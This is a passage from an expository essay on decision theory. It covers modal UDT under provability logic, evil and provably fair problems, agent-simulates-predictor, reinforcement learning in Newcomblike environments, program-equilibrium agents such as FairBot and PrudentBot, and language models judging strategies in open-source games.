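The evil problem aimed at modal UDT is hard for that agent because it can't prove enough. But for every provably fair problem that provability logic can express, adding some true statement to PA makes modal UDT choose as well as any agent could.

The proof uses the simplest statement available, a true list of what each choice pays. In the button problem, the list is "an agent that presses left gets $1,000, and an agent that presses right gets $1,000,000". The agent starts with the higher sum.

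1. It looks for a proof that if it presses left, it gets $1,000,000. There is none. If there were, the agent would press left and, since its axioms are true, would get a million dollars for it. But left pays $1,000.
2. It looks for a proof that if it presses right, it gets $1,000,000. The new axiom gives the payment for pressing right, and provable fairness ensures that this payment applies to every agent, including this one. So the proof exists, and the agent presses right.

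There is no contradiction with the earlier result, because the payer still targets the version without the extra axiom.

On its own, this theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because the added statement gives the agent the payoff table. A later improvement removes the need for a special axiom in each problem, so the agent needs no facts about the particular payer. Let PA+1 be PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. A system far enough along this sequence can prove or disprove any given statement of provability logic that contains no variables, including the statements about what each button pays. So for every provably fair problem there is some number n such that modal UDT does as well as possible if it uses PA+n or any higher system.

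How high the number must be depends on the problem, however. For any n, a payer can set an evil problem for the version of modal UDT that uses PA+n. A version with a high enough number does best on that problem, but a payer can target that version with another evil problem. So no single version does best on every provably fair problem, even though each problem has some version that does.

Modal UDT also gets at least as much as a rival in a provably fair problem if modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove which action the rival takes and what the rival gets. Say the axioms prove that the rival presses right and receives $1,000,000. Because the problem is fair, anyone who presses right receives $1,000,000, so modal UDT can prove that if it presses right, it will receive $1,000,000 too. Its search will stop there unless it has already found something at least as good.

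With weaker axioms, the agent can fail even if no payer targets it. Suppose pressing left pays $1,000,000 if PA is consistent and $1,000 if it isn't, and pressing right pays the reverse. An agent that uses only PA can't prove what either button pays, so it falls back on a default. If the default is the right button, it gets $1,000. An agent that uses PA+1 presses left and gets $1,000,000. The first version of Troll Bridge is also provably fair, and an agent that uses PA+1 can prove that the bridge is safe, so it crosses.

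### Payers that rely on proofs

These guarantees apply only to provably fair problems. In the variant of the five-and-ten problem described above, modal UDT with PA takes the $5. It proves that it would take the $10 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't, in which case the $10 would pay nothing. The agent avoids this failure if it uses a stronger system, but one can write a matching problem in which the payer searches for proofs in that system too.

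Forecasting by proof can even make it impossible for one theory to do well with two simple payers. The first pays if PA proves that the agent will press left, and the second pays if PA proves that it will press right. A program that always presses left satisfies the first payer, and one that always presses right satisfies the second. No theory that responds to its problem only through what PA can prove satisfies both:

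- To do so, it would have to press left with the first payer and right with the second, and PA would have to prove both facts.
- If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything. The theory would then find the same proofs in both problems and press the same button.
- So by proving that the theory presses different buttons, PA would also prove that it is consistent, which it can't do.

An ordinary program could read which payer it faced and give a fixed answer, so the limit applies only to agents that reason solely in this way. The limit also depends on how much the payers can prove. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* noted that if both payers used PA+100, an agent could satisfy them by doing one thing if its own proof search succeeded and another if it failed.

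Stronger payers don't entirely remove the difficulty. The post considers "escalating" modal UDT, which moves up to the next system on the ladder each time a search fails, so that later searches can take account of earlier failures. It gives an example in which a payer can't predict this agent even with a system higher than any the agent reaches, and a problem in which the agent earns less than a program that always takes the same action. It suggests giving the payer every true statement of a certain simple form, roughly that some search through the whole numbers will never find anything, although no program can list all such statements.

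### Whether the winner only computes for longer

Defenders of UDT can reply that an evil problem is a calculation slightly too hard for its target. The winner works out what the target will do and then does something else, so it has to think for longer than the target. If one agent has ten years to think and another has eleven, the second may do better without having a better decision theory. The target could do equally well if it learned the winner's answer.

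The comparison with a rival supports part of this, since it gives modal UDT at least the rival's payment once modal UDT's axioms settle both what the rival does and what the rival gets. The reply also explains why we shouldn't conclude much from the rival's success. A CDT agent that beats an FDT agent in a game aimed at FDT knows something its opponent can't use, and a game aimed at CDT would reverse their positions.

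But winners don't always think for longer. The program that always presses right does no thinking and gets $1,000,000. It is lucky, since it would have gotten $1,000 if the target had pressed right. Still, its success means the amount of computation can't be the whole explanation.

Telling the losing agent what the winner would do doesn't always help either. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a simulated agent, the payer could tell both the simulated UDT agent and the real one that a CDT agent would take both boxes. The real UDT agent would still reason that if it took both, the simulated one would have too, and the opaque box would be empty. It would therefore take one box and get $1,000,000, while the CDT agent would get $1,001,000.

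It would also have to learn what the CDT agent gets. If its axioms included the fact that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it could prove that it should take both. But if the payer had simulated an agent with that same axiom, the simulated agent would have taken both boxes too, so the opaque box would be empty and the axiom false. The payer can truthfully share this information only with an agent it hasn't targeted.

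The reply is right that the target lacks knowledge rather than good sense, but more time to think wouldn't necessarily provide that knowledge, because some facts about the payment stop being true if the target can act on them.

### Whether a narrower definition would help

A definition of fairness based only on what each choice pays cannot exclude evil problems. Once the payer has found that T presses left, it pays $1,000 for left and $1,000,000 for right. A payer with no interest in decision theory could write the same two sums on the buttons, and a follower of any sensible theory would press right. A definition that counts one problem as fair and the other as unfair must depend on how the payer describes or arrives at the sums.

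The test could require the payer to respond gradually to the target's probabilities. This would exclude the payer with ten boxes, who may move the whole prize because one probability changes slightly. With two buttons, a gradual payer could put the million on the right button with a probability equal to T's chance of pressing left, and otherwise on the left button. If T's follower tosses a fair coin, every agent gets $500,500 on average. But the requirement doesn't exclude the version with a simulated agent. If the payer fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the simulated agent's chance of taking one box, the target does best by always taking one box, and the CDT agent still gets $1,000 more.

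Skalse considers a requirement that two agents face the same problem only if they assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose. Agents that know which theory they follow will draw different conclusions from the same description. A follower of the targeted theory expects the opaque box to be empty if it takes that box, while a rival may know that the box is full. Under this requirement the two would face different problems, so evil problems would no longer show that one theory beats another on the same problem.

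Skalse notes that this standard would also disqualify some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent and a CDT agent that know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what is in the opaque box. They therefore assign different probabilities to its contents, so they count as facing different problems. FDT's defenders could hardly accept that, since their case against CDT relies on comparing what such agents earn.

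We could instead ask whether the targeted agent would have done better by choosing differently. Under FDT's counterfactuals, the payer's calculation would have changed along with the choice, so the agent would have got $1,000 either way and made no mistake. Skalse discusses a similar defence, that a theory is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a rival who takes the opaque box also seems to choose correctly, so the right choice would depend on which theory an agent already follows. This defence also judges FDT by FDT's own counterfactuals, and a CDT agent that took both of Newcomb's boxes could defend its choice in the same way, using CDT's.

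A more promising requirement is that if the payer simulates anyone, it must simulate the agent who is choosing. The version with a simulated agent would then become Newcomb's problem again, and in the button problem everyone would match their own forecast and get $1,000. This requirement would exclude the evil problems described here while still allowing Newcomb's payer. But it would also exclude many ordinary dealings with third parties. An agent may have to bargain with a particular program, or with someone who has consulted one, and that program may be a copy of one agent and not of another. We would want to know how well a decision theory handles such encounters.

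## When the payer has to look at the procedure

The fair payers described so far can work out what an agent will choose. A payer with less computing power may be able to do this for a simple program but not for a complicated one, even if both would leave the $1,000. An agent's payment then depends on how it decides, although the payer only wants to reward the choice.

### Agent simulates predictor

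Gary Drescher posed the standard case, called "agent simulates predictor." The payer forecasts the agent's choice without running the agent, using only general knowledge of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent follows UDT and has enough power to run the payer's whole program.

The agent runs that program and learns the forecast before it chooses. It then treats the payment as settled, so taking the $1,000 looks better by $1,000. The payer can foresee this without following the details, so it pays nothing. The agent gets $1,000, while a program whose only instruction is to leave the $1,000 gets $1,000,000.

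*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves this for an agent that searches for proofs. The payer uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA proves only truths. The payer checks only proofs up to a certain length, and pays the million only if it finds a proof that the agent will leave the $1,000. The agent uses PA, with no limit on proof length. As in the $10 game, it searches from the best outcome down: $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0.

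1. The payer's search is finite, so PA can reproduce it step by step. The agent can therefore prove whether the payer pays.
2. If the payer pays, the agent proves that taking the $1,000 leads to $1,001,000, the highest sum on its list, so it takes the money.
3. If the payer doesn't pay, the agent finds no proof for either of the two highest sums. It does prove that taking the money leads to $1,000, so it takes the money in this case too.
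4. This argument has a short proof in ZFC. The payer finds the proof, forecasts that the agent will take the money, and pays nothing.

The agent gets the $1,000,000 if the two sides swap methods, so that the payer searches for proofs in PA without limit and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. ZFC can then prove that the agent leaves the money if and only if PA proves that it does. From this the agent proves that leaving the money leads to $1,000,000, so it leaves it. In the original version the agent loses because it can work out the forecast without considering its own choice.

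A commenter on the post noted that the losing agent can't prove the payer's axioms are consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take the money. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves leaving leads to $0 and finds no proof that it leads to $1,000,000.

The payer with the limited search also treats some agents differently when they make the same choice:

| Agent | What it does | What the payer can prove | What it gets |
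|---|---|---|---|
| Program whose only instruction is to leave | leaves | that it leaves | $1,000,000 |
| Program that leaves if a certain enormous number is prime, which it is | leaves | nothing | $0 |
| Agent that works out the forecast first | takes | that it takes | $1,000 |

The first two programs make the same choice, but one is paid $1,000,000 more than the other. The payer therefore fails the swap test, even though it doesn't prefer one kind of procedure to another. It looks at the procedure because it has no better evidence of the choice.

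### Whether the problem is fair

Slepnev has defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games drawn as a tree of moves, programs that can call a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He considers the three basically equivalent. Agent simulates predictor doesn't fit any of them. Its difficulty comes from a limit on computing power, and none of the three classes has such a limit. Slepnev hasn't found a class of fair problems made up of ordinary programs and calls this an open question.

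Wei Dai would call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem. Agent simulates predictor meets this standard because it is a simplified version of a difficulty that arises in bargaining. In the ten-dollar game, too, the better predictor concedes to the weaker one. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* explained that being predictable helps the weaker side because it works like a binding commitment.

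Dai sees no reason to exclude a problem that a theory could handle without doing worse on others. Another participant suspected that doing well on such problems would mean doing badly on others. Dai replied that we could combine a theory that does well on these problems with one that does well on the rest. An agent using the combined theory would first identify which kind of problem it faced and then apply the theory suited to it.

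That reply works only if the payer can foresee the result of the first step. If the agent needs a long calculation to recognise the problem, the payer can't tell which theory it will apply, and the agent may again get nothing for leaving the money. Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent could avoid this by deciding quickly, with a small fraction of its computing power, so that the payer has a chance to work out the agent's choice. Slepnev thought this might lead to a solution but didn't know how to formalise it in general.

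Nesov's suggestion also shows how this payer differs from one that pays only alphabetisers. An agent that wants the million can, for that reason, make itself easier to forecast by thinking less before it commits to leaving the money. To satisfy the payer that rewards alphabetisers, it would have to stop choosing by consequences at all. The case for counting a loss against the agent is therefore stronger with this payer, even though the payment depends partly on the procedure.

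### Whether many rounds make the procedure irrelevant

Taylor suggested a way to treat the problem as fair. Suppose the agent and the payer meet many times and both know what happened in every earlier round. The payer forecasts with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them by finding patterns, often long before it could prove the statements. If an agent keeps leaving the money, the payer comes to expect this, whatever the agent's source code looks like. In the long run only the policy matters, so a program that relies on an enormous prime number earns as much per round as a one-line program with the same policy.

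Demski extends the idea to single encounters in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). Both sides can study similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same problem with less time to think. These serve as earlier rounds, although nobody plays them. A payer can then predict what a far more powerful agent will do, if the agent's choices have settled into a reliable pattern. The prediction can always be wrong, because the payer hasn't run the agent's actual calculation.

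This answers the charge of unfairness well, but only where there is a pattern to learn. In the early rounds, an agent that is hard to forecast still gets less than a simple one. And if the agent's choice depends on a calculation unlike any the payer has seen, studying similar cases won't help.

The agent also may not learn to leave the money, even over many rounds. Like the agent that explores at random, it may notice that taking the money earned $1,000 more than leaving it whenever it tried both. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* reports that standard agents built on logical inductors learn to take the money for this reason and end up with $1,000 a round.

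Instead, the theory it describes gives the agent a list of models of its environment. The agent can test whole strategies in each model, such as "always leave" or "always take". It discards models that don't match what it actually earns, picks the remaining model whose best strategy earns the most, and follows that strategy. In the correct model, "always leave" earns the million, so an agent that comes to use this model learns to leave the money.

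The method works only with a finite list of models. With an infinite list, the agent might keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the next press brings a reward. The agent also doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. The writeup also reports a failed attempt to prove that the theory does as well as it should when its models meet a strict condition, and leaves the question open.

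### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem for ordinary learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. The paper defines a Newcomblike decision process, in which the rewards and the next situation can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its action. A policy can include probabilities, such as leaving the money 70% of the time.

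Their practical example is a self-driving car. If the car chose between careful and aggressive driving at random each day, it would probably find that careful days were better because they led to fewer accidents. But once other drivers know that this type of car always drives carefully, they may cut in front of it more often, which makes its trips longer and removes some of the safety it gained.

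Their version of Newcomb's problem works like Aaronson's, with smaller sums. The agent leaves 5 with probability p, and the payer pays 10 with the same probability. Leaving is therefore worth 10p on average and taking is worth 10p + 5. An agent that leaves with probability p earns

```
p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p
```

The best policy is to always leave, which earns 10, while always taking earns 5. But at any fixed p, taking earns 5 more than leaving.

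The agents in the study estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues use the concept of a ratifiable policy to describe which policies such agents can end up following. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows this policy. In Newcomb's problem, always leaving fails this test because an agent with that policy would earn 15 by taking and 10 by leaving. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take.

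They prove that if the agent's policy settles, it settles on a strongly ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually almost always picks the action it values most, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. An agent that explores too little may never have accurate estimates for actions it has stopped trying. A weaker theorem covers this case, but it guarantees only that the actions the agent still takes are equally good. An agent that always leaves meets this condition, so it could keep earning 10 because it had stopped checking what it would earn by taking.

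Some agents never settle on a policy. When the agent can't buy the coin in Death and the two cities, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner almost always picks its favourite action and rarely explores, so it can't settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem that has a strongly ratifiable policy, but where a learner that chooses more smoothly almost surely never settles.

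Their experiments include a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5, meeting him in Damascus pays nothing, and avoiding him pays 10. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average and is also the only strongly ratifiable policy. They tested a learner that starts out choosing almost at random and gradually favours the better action, using at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each setting. It reliably reached the best policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

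Two types of learner played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner did. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. Neither type showed any sign of settling in its five runs, but Bell and colleagues couldn't prove that such learners never settle in this game.

The payer in these problems looks only at the policy, so any two agents with the same policy get the same rewards on average. How an agent learns still affects what it earns, because its learning method may lead it away from the best policy. This makes Taylor's argument less reassuring, because although many rounds may make the payment fair, an ordinary learner can learn to take the money during those rounds.

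### Programs that pay each other

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs, each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. If the payoffs again run from 3 for a lone defector to 0 for a lone cooperator, a program that cooperates raises the other's payoff by 2 and lowers its own by 1, whatever the other does. Each program is both an agent and a payer, and its code contains its payment rule.

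CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so its choice depends on the opponent's code rather than on what the opponent would do. If two programmers write the same CliqueBot in different notations, the two programs defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) looked for programs that cooperate more widely without letting anyone exploit them. These programs can't just simulate their opponents, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

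FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, avoids both problems. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use axioms that contradict each other, as long as the two sets of axioms share enough arithmetic for the proof. If FairBot's axioms prove only truths, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 1 less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the proof about DefectBot, PrudentBot adds the axiom that PA is consistent. Without this axiom, it couldn't prove that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and two PrudentBots would fail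 to cooperate.

| Program | Earns against an exact copy | Earns against a rewritten copy | Earns against CooperateBot | Earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but PrudentBot cooperates only with FairBot. It distinguishes them by what they would do in a hypothetical game against DefectBot. PrudentBot's cooperation therefore depends on more of the opponent's policy than its choice in the present game. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how opponents treat it.

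### Whether these programs respond to code or behaviour

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's behaviour. The researchers prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot lacks this property because it treats a rewritten copy of itself differently from an exact copy.

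A modal agent reads the other agent's code but responds to what it can prove the other agent does, which can differ from what that agent actually does. For example, an agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does. But FairBot can't prove this in PA, so FairBot defects and the agent gets 0, whereas CooperateBot would get 2. The same difficulty arises in the agent simulates predictor problem, because the payer rewards a choice only if it can foresee it.

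The difficulty persists even with stronger axioms. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of cautious FairBots, each requiring stronger axioms than the last to cooperate. They report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with FairBots far enough along the series.

A payer that responds only to behaviour can still be unreasonable. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if it can prove that the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot. If two modal agents treat some modal agent differently, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as all others against every opponent.

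### Language models that read the code

Searching for proofs about an arbitrary program is rarely practical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. A language model can instead read a program much as a person does and judge what it will probably do.

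In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When meaningless strings replaced every name in the code, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it relied mostly on what the programs do. Qwen 2.5 Coder, a weaker model, answered without step-by-step reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.8%.

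If a payer relied on the weaker model, its payments would often depend on how the code was worded. Even the small drop for o4-mini may hide some of this effect. If the new names made some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, individual programs could gain or lose payments while overall accuracy hardly changed.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for two games and revise them over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first round. Later programs did so much less and responded more to the history of play. This fits the idea that code matters less once there is a record of behaviour, although the models could still read the code between rounds.

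Glass replaced programs with short written strategies. In each round, one player reads the other player's strategy, then either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model decides what the strategy implies. Glass calls a strategy extensional if it treats two opponents alike whenever they behave alike towards everyone and receive the same treatment. A strategy that reacts to labels, style or secret passwords is not extensional, and the tournament banned secret passwords.

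Of the nine strategies, Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest at 59.1. Always taking scored lowest at 40.4. When two Mirrors meet, their instructions allow both sharing and taking, and the model chose sharing. When two FairBots meet, Löb's theorem determines which outcome occurs.

Two other models gave the same answer as the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. The differences were in borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as cooperative. These differences can greatly affect earnings, because a strategy gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. A strategy therefore earns more if its text makes its behaviour clear, and two strategies with the same intended behaviour may earn different amounts because one of them is misread.

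### Payers who care about the procedure itself

The payers above would stop looking at the procedure if they could see the behaviour directly, but other payers would keep looking at it. A writer in a forum discussion of fairness observed that people would probably react differently to two agents that do the same thing if only one agent's algorithm produced conscious experience. For example, someone might give money to a conscious program but not to an unconscious one that says and does exactly the same things.

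That payer fails the swap test, and better forecasting wouldn't change this. But the payer may have a good reason to care whether a program is conscious, since a conscious program may benefit from the money in a way that an unconscious one can't. The payer who rewards alphabetisers has no comparable reason. In both cases, an agent that misses the payment hasn't chosen badly, because another agent would have earned the money by making the same choices.

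It isn't always obvious whether a payer values the procedure itself or the behaviour it leads to. Barasz and colleagues give the joking example of someone with a cold who could stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This has the form of a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody cooperates in return by infecting friends.

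Barasz and colleagues give two conditions that would change the case. If the virus could predict its host and mutate accordingly, the host might bargain with it, and would then be responding to the virus's policy. If the host cared about the virus's welfare as much as about healthy friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The host would then have a reason to be kind to the virus even if the virus always behaved the same way.

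Another participant in the forum discussion objected to calling such treatment unfair at all. They argued that people constantly respond to how others think, and that a rock with "cooperate" written on it differs from an agent that cooperates because of how others reason. People do treat each other this way, but part of the difference between the rock and the agent is behavioural, since the agent would defect against some opponents and the rock wouldn't. PrudentBot can detect that part even though its choice depends only on what each would do. The rest of the difference matters only to a payer who would treat the two differently even if they behaved alike with everyone.
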